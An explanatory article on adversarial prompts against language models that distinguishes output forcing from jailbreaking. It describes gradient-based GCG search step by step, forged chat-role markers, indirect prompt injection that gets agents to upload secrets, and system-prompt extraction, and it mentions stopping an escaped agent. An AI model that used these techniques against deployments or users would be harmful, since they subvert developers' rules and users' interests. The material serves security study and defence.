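# Forcing a language model's exact output and breaking its refusals: two different threats

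## How language models produce text and tool calls, and how attackers reach them

An adversarial prompt is an input that makes a large language model behave in a way its developer or user does not want. Some are written by hand and others are found by automated search. Attackers use them for two purposes. In output forcing, the attacker wants the model to produce a particular output chosen in advance, such as a web address, a command or a payment to a certain account, or at least the values in it that matter. In refusal-breaking, better known as jailbreaking, the attacker wants any useful answer to a request that the developer trained the model to refuse. Both attacks act on the same underlying mechanism, which is simpler than it appears from the products built around it.

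### Tokens and probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English words are a single token, but other languages need more. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows a twelve-word German title that takes 27 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop ends when the model produces a special end-of-response token.

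Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Once "all" is in place, the next distribution gives "the" 0.77. Suppose, to finish the phrase, that "fish" then gets 0.50. The probability of the three-token text is the product of the three:

P(all the fish) = 0.44 × 0.77 × 0.50 ≈ 0.17

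Each factor is a conditional probability, so 0.77 is the probability of "the" given the prompt and the "all" already produced. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same product for a text of any length, and much of the later attack research builds on it. A long text can be unlikely even when each of its tokens is likely. If every token of a 100-token text has a probability of 0.99, the model has a 37% chance of producing the whole text. At 0.90 per token, the chance is about 1 in 38,000.

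The output also depends on how the software picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so "your" would follow "thanks for" about one time in seven. Lowering the temperature setting brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. The probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1, and "temperature 0" usually means greedy decoding. An attacker who wants "all the fish" gets it about one time in six under plain sampling. Under greedy decoding the attacker gets it every time, provided that each of the three tokens is the most probable at its step. "All" meets this condition with a probability of 0.44 because the next most probable token has 0.33.

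Most products sample, because greedy decoding tends to produce dull, repetitive text, while researchers often test at temperature 0 to get stable results. Even then, results vary slightly, because the way a server groups requests changes the order of its arithmetic and occasionally the output. For this reason, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) ran each configuration in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* three to five times at temperature 0.

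### One sequence for everything

To turn a model that continues text into a chatbot, the surrounding software uses a chat template to write the whole conversation as one long text, with markers showing where each message starts and whose it is. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, documentation for a library of open models, explains that the chat is "still just a sequence of tokens". The markers are a convention the model learns in training. Hugging Face gives the example of two models fine-tuned from the same base that use different markers, and each would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. To get a reply, the software adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead. A developer can also write the first few words of the reply, and the model will continue from those as if they were its own.

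This sequence contains more than the user's question. It begins with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which can run to thousands of tokens. Earlier messages and replies follow, along with, increasingly, material the model has fetched, such as search results, emails and files. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the authority each role is supposed to have: system prompts take priority over user messages, and the model should use tool output as information but never follow it as instructions.

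The network's design does not enforce that ranking. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, point out that only the markers distinguish the messages, and that instructions hidden in an email pass through the same computation as legitimate ones. The model learns any separation between them in training, and two recent experiments show how weak that separation can be.

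Zhan and colleagues tested how much the encoding of these markers matters. A marker is normally a reserved token, a single vocabulary entry that appears at every real message boundary during the model's later training. An attacker can type the same characters into a web page, and the server's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, determines whether they reach the model as the reserved token or as several ordinary word-pieces. When the researchers encoded forged markers as ordinary word-pieces instead of reserved tokens, without changing any characters, the share of attacks that worked fell by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of four families of open models. Much of a forged marker's effect therefore comes from the reserved token, which the party running the server could prevent attackers from producing. However, among the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, Zhan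 and colleagues found 255 whose tokenizers are configured so that the usual option for preventing this has no effect on the special tokens that mark tool output.

For the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, the drop was only 8 points, because the model detected the forged turn from its wording when it reasoned before answering. When the researchers suppressed the reasoning, the drop grew to 50 points.

Ye and colleagues find that wording can override genuine role markers. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify from a model's internal activations which role it was assigning to a piece of text. The training texts were identical for every role, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They then placed an entire short conversation about gardening inside user markers. The probes still gave the passages written in the style of the model's private reasoning an 85% probability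 of being reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where they measured the most.

These findings conflict on whether markers or style matter more, and the answer seems to vary by model and by test. This makes only a modest difference to an attacker, who can easily imitate style, and markers too wherever the server lets them through.

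### Refusal training

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict enormous amounts of web text, but gives it no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add that tendency in later stages, which Jurafsky and Martin outline. The first, instruction tuning, trains the model on requests paired with good responses, some of which are refusals. For example, the model learns to decline when asked how to obtain someone's social security number, and to say why. The next stage, preference alignment, uses pairs of candidate responses in which a human or another model chose one and rejected the other. Training raises the probability of the chosen kind of response and lowers that of the rejected kind. As a result, for certain requests, the opening tokens of a refusal become much more likely than those of an answer. The model mostly keeps its ability to write the answer, which is why Zou and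 colleagues called such training a "repair" applied after the fact to models already capable of harmful output.

### Tool calls

An agent is a language model that can act by calling other programs, such as a search engine, a calendar or a payment system. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model writes a request in a fixed format, and other software carries it out.

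The developer first lists the available tools, each with a name, a description and a schema, which is a specification of the arguments the tool takes. These definitions end up as tokens too; according to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the service places them in the system message. From there the model can answer in prose or write a call. Anthropic's *Tutorial* for developers builds a calendar agent around one such tool, and a call to it might look roughly like this, with simplified fields:

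```json
{
  "name": "create_calendar_event",
  "arguments": {
    "title": "Dentist",
    "start": "2026-12-11T09:30",
    "attendees": ["sam@example.com"]
  }
}
```

The appointment doesn't exist until the surrounding software parses the text, extracts the arguments and creates the event. The software then sends a confirmation back to the model as a further message, and the model may make more calls before it writes a final answer. Some tools, such as web search, run entirely on the provider's servers, and a single request may trigger several searches before the developer's application gets anything back.

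The software generally can't determine why the model wrote one address and not another. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls conform to the schema, which helps catch malformed requests, but a schema that requires a list of email addresses allows a stranger's address as well as Sam's. An attacker who gets the model to write a few chosen tokens in the right place can therefore trigger an action. Every tool result also joins the same sequence as the developer's instructions, so an agent that opens a web page adds someone else's writing to its own prompt.

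### Where the attacker stands

The obvious attacker is the user, who types the prompt, reads the reply and can try again. The user controls only part of what the model receives, because the developer's system prompt comes before the user's message and the template's markers surround it. Users do most refusal-breaking, because the person who wants the forbidden answer is usually the one asking for it. Hofer and colleagues call it direct prompt injection when the user's message aims to override the developer's instructions.

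In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in an email, a web page or a shared file and waits for someone else's agent to fetch them, without ever talking to the model directly. This attack works against the agent's user, who may never see the instructions, whereas a user who jailbreaks a chatbot is working against the developer's rules.

Researchers make different assumptions about what such an attacker knows and controls. Zhan and colleagues let the attacker control the contents of one tool result and nothing else. Hofer and colleagues assume that the attacker also knows the agent's full design, including its prompt templates and tool schemas, following the cryptographic principle that security should not depend on keeping the design secret. They distinguish attackers who know exactly which task the user will set from those who must write one injection to cover many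 possible tasks. Someone planting text on a public web page seems closer to the second case.

Either attacker can pursue either aim. Ye and colleagues used a single technique, text that imitates the model's own reasoning. It got models to answer harmful requests when placed in the user's message, and it got agents to upload a file of secrets to a remote server when placed in a web page.

### Access, transfer and the success rate

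Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. White-box access means having the model's weights, the numbers set during training. With the weights, an attacker can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output probabilities. Anyone can get this access to an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights. Black-box access means only sending inputs and reading outputs, which is all that customers of a closed model have.

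An attacker with only black-box access to a closed model can develop an attack on an open model and try it, unchanged, on the closed one. If it works, the attack transfers. In 2023, Zou and colleagues searched for strings that broke refusals on small open models, and those strings worked up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% of the time on Claude. They suspected that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open models, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. In 2026, Hofer and colleagues studied tool calls and found that injections tuned on open models of about four billion parameters did not transfer to GPT-5. The two sets of attacks had different aims and targeted different generations of model, so comparing them doesn't by itself show which of these differences explains the results.

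The usual measure in this work is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attack meets its criterion. It matters which of the two a paper counts. Against GPT-5, the best method Hofer and colleagues tested had a success rate of about 5%, but it succeeded on 30% of cases when one success in four independent attempts was enough. Four attempts averaging 5% could succeed on at most 20% of cases, so either the 5% is loosely rounded or the two figures count attempts differently. The 30% figure is more relevant when an attacker can send the same email four times.

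Studies also differ in what they count as a successful attack. Zhan and colleagues count a success once the attacker's tool appears among the calls parsed from the model's next output. Hofer and colleagues use AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces, banks and travel services that automatically checks whether the email was actually sent or the money moved. This test is harder to pass, so the two studies' success rates are not directly comparable. The criterion can change the rate even when the method and model stay the same. When Zou and colleagues attacked Vicuna, they succeeded in 99 of 100 cases when any wording of the harmful behaviour counted, and in 88 of 100 when the output had to match a fixed string.

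## What each kind of attack counts as success

Stating exactly which outputs count as a success is the clearest way to tell output forcing from refusal-breaking.

### Target sets

Let x be the whole prompt, including whatever part of it the attacker controls, and let S be the target set, meaning all the outputs that would satisfy the attacker. The model gives every possible output y a probability p(y | x). The attacker's chance of success is the total for the outputs in S:

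P(output in S | x) = sum of p(y | x) over all y in S

The attacker looks for an input x that makes the total probability of the outputs in S high. S has one member or very few in output forcing, but it is vast in refusal-breaking, because useful answers to the same request differ in wording, order, length and even language. Each answer may be extremely unlikely, but a million answers with a probability of one in ten million each add up to a 10% chance of success.

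In the toy example from the previous section, an attacker who needs "all the fish" succeeds 17% of the time under plain sampling, and one who accepts any text beginning with "all" succeeds 44% of the time. Adding outputs to a target set can never lower the chance of success, since everything that counted before still counts. But when neither of two sets contains the other, their sizes alone don't determine which attack is harder. A model asked for the capital of France will answer "Paris" almost every time, so a target with a single member can be very easy to hit, while refusal training can push the combined probability of millions of useful answers close to zero.

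When S contains a single text t, the total is just p(t | x), which an attacker with the model's weights can compute exactly. Zou and colleagues use its negative logarithm, −log p(t | x), the token-forcing loss. It is about 1.8 for "all the fish" and would be zero if the model were certain to produce the target. For refusal-breaking, the total can't be computed this way because nobody can list every useful answer. Zou and colleagues considered targeting one specific harmful answer, but this would treat that answer as the "ground truth" when others would serve as well and may be more natural outputs for the model. It would also fit only one request, and they wanted a string that would work on many. They instead used the opening words of a compliant reply as a proxy target.

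Strictly, p(t | x) is the probability that the output begins with t. Unless t includes the end-of-response token, the model may keep writing, and what it writes next can matter a lot.

### Degrees of control

Measuring how much of the output the attacker fixes is more informative than counting the outputs in S, because attackers often care about only part of the output. Suppose an attacker wants a calendar agent to add the attacker's address to a meeting. A huge number of different calls would succeed because the title and time can be anything, but the address must be the attacker's.

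Under verbatim control, the attacker chooses every token. Executable commands often need close to this level of control, since one stray character can break them. Under value-level control, the attacker chooses the values that matter, such as a recipient or an address, and the model writes the rest. Under goal-level control, the attacker chooses only the outcome, such as deleting next week's meetings, and the model selects which tools to call and with what arguments.

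For any one attack, these sets of successful outputs are nested. The verbatim call is one of the calls that contain the right value, and those calls are some of the ways to reach the goal. A given prompt's success rate therefore can't fall when the attacker's requirements loosen.

Output forcing includes both verbatim and value-level control. Goal-level control is closer to refusal-breaking, because a user who jailbreaks a chatbot also starts with a set request and accepts any useful answer. But the attacker's goal may be something that developers don't train models to refuse, such as deleting meetings, which is an ordinary task for a calendar agent.

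### Narrow, forbidden, and by whom

Discussions of these attacks often conflate three independent questions: how narrow the target is, whether its content is forbidden, and whether the attacker is the user or a third party. A particular 15-digit number is a narrow target with harmless content. A particular insult is just as narrow, but most chatbots are trained not to say it. Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon will accept any wording, but the content is forbidden. Someone who wants a chatbot to ramble for thousands of tokens, to run up its owner's bill, has a broad target with no forbidden content. In all four cases, the attacker could be the user or someone who planted text for the model to read.

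Whether an attack counts as refusal-breaking also depends on whose rule it breaks. A model's developer trains it to refuse certain requests everywhere. A company that deploys the model may add its own rules in the system prompt, such as never promising a refund. Users also have wishes, such as not having their passwords emailed to strangers. Refusal-breaking in the strict sense covers only the developer's trained refusals, and an attack can break a company's rules or harm a user without triggering any of them.

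### "Jailbreak" and "prompt injection"

The usual terms in this field are "jailbreak" and "prompt injection". They mostly distinguish attacks by who carries them out and whose instructions they override, and neither specifies how exact the result must be.

Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who coined "prompt injection", complained that people kept using the term to mean jailbreaking. In his definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection attacks an application by joining untrusted input to the developer's trusted prompt. Willison holds that an attack without this joining is not prompt injection. The name comes from SQL injection, in which an attacker smuggles database commands into an input such as a web form. Jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into the model itself.

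Under this definition, a user can carry out a prompt injection, because the software joins the user's message to the system prompt. Others reserve the term for attacks by third parties. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, quotes Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, who described prompt injections as malicious instructions that attackers hide "in websites, emails, or other sources". Stuckey's examples of attackers' goals range from biasing an agent's opinion while it shops to leaking private data such as login credentials. The term therefore covers both attacks that can succeed with any wording, such as biasing an opinion, and attacks that often need some exact output. Leaked credentials, for example, are useful to the attacker only if they go somewhere the attacker can read them, which will often mean one exact address.

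The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has changed how it classifies jailbreaking. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, objected that an earlier edition of its guide to attacks on AI made jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection. The 2025 edition (NIST, 2025) uses a wider heading, "direct prompting attack", for attacks by the system's primary user. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack that aims to get round restrictions on the model's output, while only a third party can carry out an indirect prompt injection. The categories still overlap somewhat, since the guide elsewhere gives a jailbreak as an example of what an attacker might inject.

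NIST also sorts attacks by their aim: disrupting a service, violating its integrity, compromising privacy or enabling misuse. Jailbreaks fall under misuse, and extracting a system prompt falls under privacy. An integrity violation is any attack that makes the system produce output in line with the attacker's objective. Examples include a user getting an agent to run their own database query, which may have to be correct to the character, and an attacker simply making a summary come out wrong. An attack's category therefore doesn't show how precise the attack was.

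The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose lists of top risks guide many developers, classifies these attacks in yet another way. OWASP's *LLM01*, an entry from its earlier list, treats "direct prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" as two names for one thing, which includes getting a model to reveal its system prompt. The new edition, published in August 2026, defines prompt injection as any input, from a legitimate user or an attacker, that changes the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). That definition covers output forcing, refusal-breaking and accidents. The new list has a separate category for "hidden context exposure", according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026).

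"Jailbreak" can be used just as broadly. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, defines it as getting a model past its safety behaviour or guardrails, whether by prompting or by altering the weights. The attacker may then extract data or invoke tools. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff (2024) describes first regarding jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection, then being convinced by a conversation on X that the two are distinct problems.

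A paper on jailbreaks may count an attack as successful only if the model outputs an exact string, while a paper on prompt injection may count any departure from the user's task. Readers have to check each paper's scoring rule to find out which standard it used.

### Trying the definitions on real cases

In early 2024, most automated attacks on chat models were meant to get past refusals. In *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) showed that the same search methods could be used to pursue almost any outcome. They mainly attacked the 7-billion-parameter (7B) chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, under a system prompt that Meta later dropped because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. They had the model's weights and mostly used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method from Zou and colleagues that improves a string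 by swapping one token at a time, using gradients. The resulting strings are mostly gibberish. Llama 2 is now several generations old, so these results are poor evidence about current models, but they are a good test of the definitions because the attacks had such varied targets.

Their success rate is the average share of the target text that appeared in a reply, measured over 50 sampled replies for each attack. A score of 100% means that the whole target appeared every time, but a lower score doesn't show how often that happened. A score of 41% could mean that 41% of the replies contained the full target and the rest contained none of it, or that every reply contained 41% of it.

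| Case | What the attacker fixed | Did it break a trained refusal? | Result on the 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number sequence | Every token | No | 100%, with 256 attack tokens |
| Two-word obscenity | Every token | Yes, for a moment | Up to 100%, with 8 or 16 tokens |
| Web address | Every token | No | The model gives the address when asked for a translation |
| Refund promise | Every token | No, but it broke the company's rule | 100%, with 64 tokens |
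| Unseen system prompt | A rule that picks out the text | No, but it broke the system prompt's own rule | About 90% |
| Unseen system prompt, emailed out | The same rule, plus a recipient | As above | About 55% |
| End of conversation | One token | No | The reply ends at once, with 16 tokens |
| Runaway reply | Only that it should be long | No | Average length rises from 128 to 6,019 tokens, with 64 attack tokens |

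The number sequence is the purest example of output forcing. The attack raised the model's probability of producing those digits from effectively zero to effectively one. The 70-billion-parameter version behaved similarly. Longer sequences needed longer attack strings. Geiping and colleagues suspected that the attack string's length has to grow faster than the target's, but their results were too noisy to confirm it.

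The obscenity is both fixed and forbidden, as Meta had trained these models to answer hostile messages politely. In one example that scored 100%, the model produced the obscenity, then apologised and said that it could not comply. The 13-billion-parameter model followed the obscenity with a remark about this being a safe and respectful space. The attack succeeded only for someone who wanted those two words, because it didn't make the model willing to go on swearing. An attack can therefore force a forbidden text without weakening the model's other refusals.

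For the web address, the attack used only Chinese characters. The text is nonsense to a Chinese speaker, but a user who can't read Chinese might reasonably paste it into a chatbot and ask for a translation, and the model would then reply with the attacker's link. One of the links, to a video, was probably in Llama 2's training data, and another was new. This case doesn't fit neatly into the division between user and third party, because the attack arrives in the user's own message but the user is the victim.

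The refund case uses an imaginary car dealership. Its system prompt tells the chatbot that all sales are final, that its answers are legally binding, and that it must never give a refund, whatever the complaint. The attack got the chatbot to promise a complete refund on a $100,000 Honda Civic and ask for the customer's bank details. Meta has no general reason to train a model against promising refunds, so the attack broke the dealership's rule. In an example on the 70-billion-parameter model, the score was about 41%.

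The target of a forced end of conversation is a single token, the one that marks the end of a response. Every normal reply closes with this token, so it is harmless in itself, and the damage comes from its timing. Geiping and colleagues searched for strings that would trigger it whatever the user had asked. They point out that someone could use such a string to interrupt an agent's work, but also, in principle, to stop an agent that had escaped control.

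The runaway reply is harder to classify because the search and the attack had different targets. Geiping and colleagues searched for a string that would produce a verbatim target, "Hello There" repeated 24 times. The model broke out of its usual chat format and produced page after page of gibberish rather than simply repeating the phrase. For an attacker who wants to waste computing time, this is a complete success, since any long reply will do.

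System prompt extraction is the hardest case to classify. Geiping and colleagues instructed the model never to reveal its prompt. They then searched for one string that would make the model repeat whatever system prompt came before it, tuning the string on one set of prompts and testing it on others. The attacker doesn't know the target text, so this isn't output forcing if "fixed by the attacker in advance" is read literally. But it looks even less like refusal-breaking, because each conversation has only one system prompt to reproduce.

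One solution is to let the target set depend on the context. If c is the hidden system prompt, then S(c) = {c}. The attacker fixes this rule in advance, and the text it requires varies with the conversation. The attack then counts as output forcing, which seems the better classification, because only one output satisfies the rule in any given context. In the version with a sending step, the string also made the model write a call to an imagined email service. The body of the message depended on the context, but the recipient was fixed.

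### How close is close enough

An overlap score treats every target alike, but a near miss matters far more for some targets than for others. A web address that is 90% right fails, because it leads nowhere or to somebody else's site. A system prompt that is 90% right gives a competitor nearly everything, and even a loose paraphrase might be useful. The exact wording of the refund promise hardly matters, because "we'll return all your money" would commit the dealership just as firmly. The 41% on the larger model could therefore be too low if some replies promised a refund in other words, or too high if some contained only fragments, such as the request for bank details without the promise.

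For output forcing, a sensible test would require an exact match where a change would spoil the effect and accept paraphrase elsewhere. This is straightforward for value-level control, where a program extracts the address or account number and compares it with the attacker's, ignoring the surrounding prose. The program's writer must still decide whether the forced text has to open the reply, can appear anywhere in it, or has to be the whole reply. The obscenity followed by an apology meets the first two criteria but not the third. A phishing link works anywhere in a reply, but extra words around a command may stop it from running.

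To decide whether an attack has broken a model's refusals, a person or another model has to judge whether the answer is useful, and shortcuts can go badly wrong. In one experiment, Geiping and colleagues tried to suppress refusals by searching for strings that made a list of standard refusal messages unlikely. They found such strings, but Llama 2 still refused, now in mock-Shakespearean English. It told one user that photographing a neighbour through a hijacked webcam was the act of "a scurvy knave". A program that only checked replies for the standard phrases would have counted these refusals as successful jailbreaks.

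People can agree on what a model wrote but disagree about which answers it should have withheld. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by disabling both for all customers. Anthropic understood the reason to be a suspected jailbreak of Fable 5. Willison (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown the government's report. By her account, researchers gave Fable 5 code with known or planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches.

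Moussouris thought the model was working as intended. Anthropic called it a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". "Narrow" seems to refer to the range of requests the method works on, not to how exact the output is. The dispute is about what belongs in S. If S includes anything that reveals a vulnerability, then almost every good security patch counts as a successful jailbreak. If S includes only finished attack code, the model's reply did not qualify, because the researchers had to build the scripts themselves.

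## How a model is made to produce an exact text

An attacker has two main ways to make a model produce a text chosen in advance. The first is to search for an input, often a meaningless one, that makes the text the model's most likely output. The second is to put the text in the prompt and get the model to repeat it. Searching takes a lot of computation and usually requires the model's weights. The second method needs neither, but it fails if the model declines or ignores the request.

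### Searching for an input

The search tries to lower the token-forcing loss. Because the target's probability is a product with one factor per token, the loss is a sum with one term per token. For a target made of the tokens t1 to tT:

L(x) = −log p(t1 | x) − log p(t2 | x, t1) − … − log p(tT | x, t1, …, tT−1)

Here x is the whole prompt, and the attacker may control only a few of its tokens. Each term is calculated as if the model had already produced the earlier target tokens correctly. A single pass over the prompt and target together therefore gives all the terms, so checking one candidate input is quick.

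Finding good candidates is much harder. An attacker can't nudge a word slightly, because no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". With 20 tokens to choose and a vocabulary of about 30,000, there are some 600,000 ways to change just one of them. GCG uses gradients to decide which changes to try. With the settings that Zou and colleagues used, one step goes like this:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at each of the 20 positions, as if the choice of token were continuous. This estimates, for every token in the vocabulary, how much the loss would fall if that token stood there.
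2. Shortlist the 256 most promising tokens at each position, which makes 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Pick 512 of these swaps at random and run the model on each resulting prompt to get its exact loss.
4. Keep the swap with the lowest loss, and start again from the new string.

The exact check matters because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large change. Each step keeps the best of the 512 swaps even if the result is slightly worse than the current string, so the loss sometimes rises. Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps for each target, or 256,000 trial prompts.

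AutoPrompt, an older method, differs from GCG mainly in choosing one position first and trying replacements only there. This difference had a large effect when Zou and colleagues tested both methods on harmful strings averaging about 16 tokens, with 20 optimised tokens as the entire user message. GCG made Vicuna produce the exact string in 88% of cases and Llama 2 in 57%, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt.

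*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) describes a way to avoid a separate search for each target. The method fixes the response and samples prompts for it from a language model that can fill in any part of a prompt-and-response pair. It aims for high-scoring responses, which need not be exact matches.

### How one token can spoil the target

Suppose the target is a four-token web address, and the current attack string already makes three of the tokens likely. The search is comparing two possible swaps. All the numbers are invented.

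| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Whole target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current string | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.002 | 0.90 | 0.13% | 6.6 |
| Swap A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.95 | 0.17% | 6.4 |
| Swap B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 13% | 2.0 |

The third token accounts for 6.2 of the original loss of 6.6. Swap A makes the other three tokens more likely, which barely reduces the loss. Swap B makes those three less likely but makes the whole address about a hundred times more likely, so GCG would keep B.

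If the model writes the wrong third token, it continues from that token. The 0.90 for the fourth token then no longer applies, because it depends on the first three being correct.

The loss is also an imperfect guide to whether an attack works. In one ten-token target, every token might have a probability of 0.51. In another, nine tokens might have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth only 0.001, because a different token is far more likely there. The losses are nearly the same, 6.7 and 7.0, and plain sampling produces each target about one time in a thousand. But greedy decoding produces the first target every time and never produces the second.

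Real results show a similar gap. On Vicuna, the average losses of AutoPrompt and GCG were fairly close, at 0.5 and 0.1, compared with 2.3 and 2.9 for two other methods that never produced an exact string. But AutoPrompt succeeded 25% of the time and GCG 88%. If these losses are averages per token, as is usual, they correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.61 for AutoPrompt and 0.90 for GCG, a difference that becomes very large when multiplied over 16 tokens.

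### Getting the model to copy

Language models copy text from their prompts so easily that it complicates attempts to define memorisation. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) objected to an existing definition that counts a text as memorised if any prompt makes the model produce it. The prompt might contain the text and an instruction to repeat it, and models that are good at repeating will "output any string they are asked to".

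A model can easily reproduce a text exactly when the prompt contains it, because it can copy each token. Once the model has written the first six tokens of an address, it can find the same six in the prompt and continue with the seventh. In a search for a short string that produces the target, each additional target token is one more condition that the string must meet. A longer target lengthens a copying prompt by the same amount and makes it only slightly less reliable. If the model copies each token with a probability of 0.999, it reproduces a 100-token text exactly about 90% of the time.

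All this assumes that the model will comply with the request. It may have been trained not to say the text, or a system prompt may forbid it. If the request is in a web page, it competes with what the user wanted, and some models are trained to ignore such requests. In these cases, the attacker has given the model the exact text but still has to get it to comply, and search can help with that too.

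A prompt can also be much shorter than the text it forces, if the model has memorised the text. Schwarzschild and colleagues used GCG to look for the shortest prompt that would produce a given text exactly. They started with five tokens, removed one after each success and added five after each failure. Two optimised tokens, together with a request for a famous quote, were enough to make Llama 2's 7B chat model produce one famous quotation. A system prompt telling the model to abstain from famous quotes stopped that attack, but a newly optimised string got past it. The search did not find such short prompts for texts that appeared online after the model's training.

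Patterns are another exception, since a short request to count from 1 to 1,000 produces thousands of predictable characters. An attacker's newly registered web address follows no such pattern and the model hasn't memorized it, so the prompt has to contain its characters in some form.

### How much an input can dictate

Under greedy decoding, each prompt has one output. An attacker who chooses L tokens from a vocabulary of size V has V^L possible prompts, so no search over them can produce more than V^L different outputs. Surrounding text that the attacker can't change doesn't raise this limit.

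With a vocabulary of V = 50,000 tokens, choosing one token takes log2(50,000) ≈ 15.6 bits of information. A 15-token prompt carries 234 bits, and a random 10-token target needs 156. On average there are about 3 × 10^23 such prompts for every target, so a search has many to choose from. Five-token prompts carry only 78 bits, so they can produce at most V^5 of the V^10 targets, or about 3 in 10^24, no matter how good the search is.

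Sampling doesn't remove this limit. For any one prompt, the probabilities of all possible 10-token openings add up to one, so across all five-token prompts they add up to at most V^5. There are V^10 possible targets, so even the best five-token prompt for a random target succeeds with an average probability of at most 3 in 10^24.

V^L is only an upper limit, because many prompts lead to the same output. For example, thousands of differently worded questions have the answer "Paris". *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts leave a transformer, the usual kind of language model, in different internal states, but different states can still produce the same text.

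Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that, for almost any setting of a GPT-style model's weights and any given output, some input produces that output. This does not contradict the limit on what prompts of ordinary tokens can produce, because their inputs are arbitrary lists of numbers fed in where the tokens' vectors would normally go, and there are infinitely many of those. They note that the proof gives no efficient way to find the input. For someone typing ordinary tokens, a more practical argument that most targets are reachable is that the model can be told to copy the target. Five tokens of instruction and a ten-token target fit in a 15-token prompt.

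Experiments on small targets suggest that having enough prompt tokens to encode a target doesn't guarantee that the model can be made to produce it. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, placed up to ten optimised tokens before a short Wikipedia passage and tried to control the token that followed. They could make the model give the passage's true next word at least 97% of the time. When they picked the target at random from the model's vocabulary, they succeeded only 46% of the time on Falcon-7b. Ten of that model's tokens carry 160 bits and the target needs only 16, so limited prompt capacity can't explain the failures.

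One explanation is that the search missed prompts that do exist, and Bhargava and colleagues present their figures as lower bounds for this reason. Another is that the passage itself kept the model from producing the target. They prove that in a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, fixed text can make the result so different from the desired one that no k added tokens can correct it. The limit loosens as k grows. When the search succeeded, the target's initial probability was a surprisingly poor predictor of how many tokens it took to force it. Some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary needed four or fewer.

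### Fort's exchange rate

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much input control an attacker needs per token of output. Most of the experiments bypass tokens. A model first converts each token into a vector, a list of 512 to 2,560 numbers in the models Fort used. Fort altered these vectors directly, using gradients, to force sequences of random tokens under greedy decoding. The results fit a simple formula:

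t_max = κfa/n

Here t_max is the target length at which the attack succeeds half the time, a is the number of input tokens whose vectors the attacker controls, and f is the fraction of the numbers in each vector that the attacker can alter. The same alteration must work in n different contexts, each with its own target. The constant κ depends on the model. It was about 120 for the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open family of models, so altering the vector of one input token could fix around 120 tokens of output.

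The sizes of the vectors explain much of this power. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia, one vector holds 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. With κ = 24, it controls 24 × 15.6 ≈ 380 bits of output, so the attacker needs about 22 bits of input for each bit of output. Fort finds that this ratio stays between about 16 and 25 across the Pythia family, although the largest model has 40 times as many parameters as the smallest. The ratio was 49 for Microsoft's Phi-1, so the range doesn't hold for every model. On the smallest Pythia, up to 100 random tokens could separate the alteration from the target with no visible loss of strength.

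Replacing actual tokens was far weaker than altering the vectors, because tokens give the attacker far fewer bits to work with. On the same 70-million-parameter model, Fort needed about 12 attack tokens to force one random token, 17 to force two and 33 to force four, or about 8 attack tokens per output token on average. Measured in bits, replacing tokens was more efficient than altering the vectors, using about 8 bits of input per bit of output.

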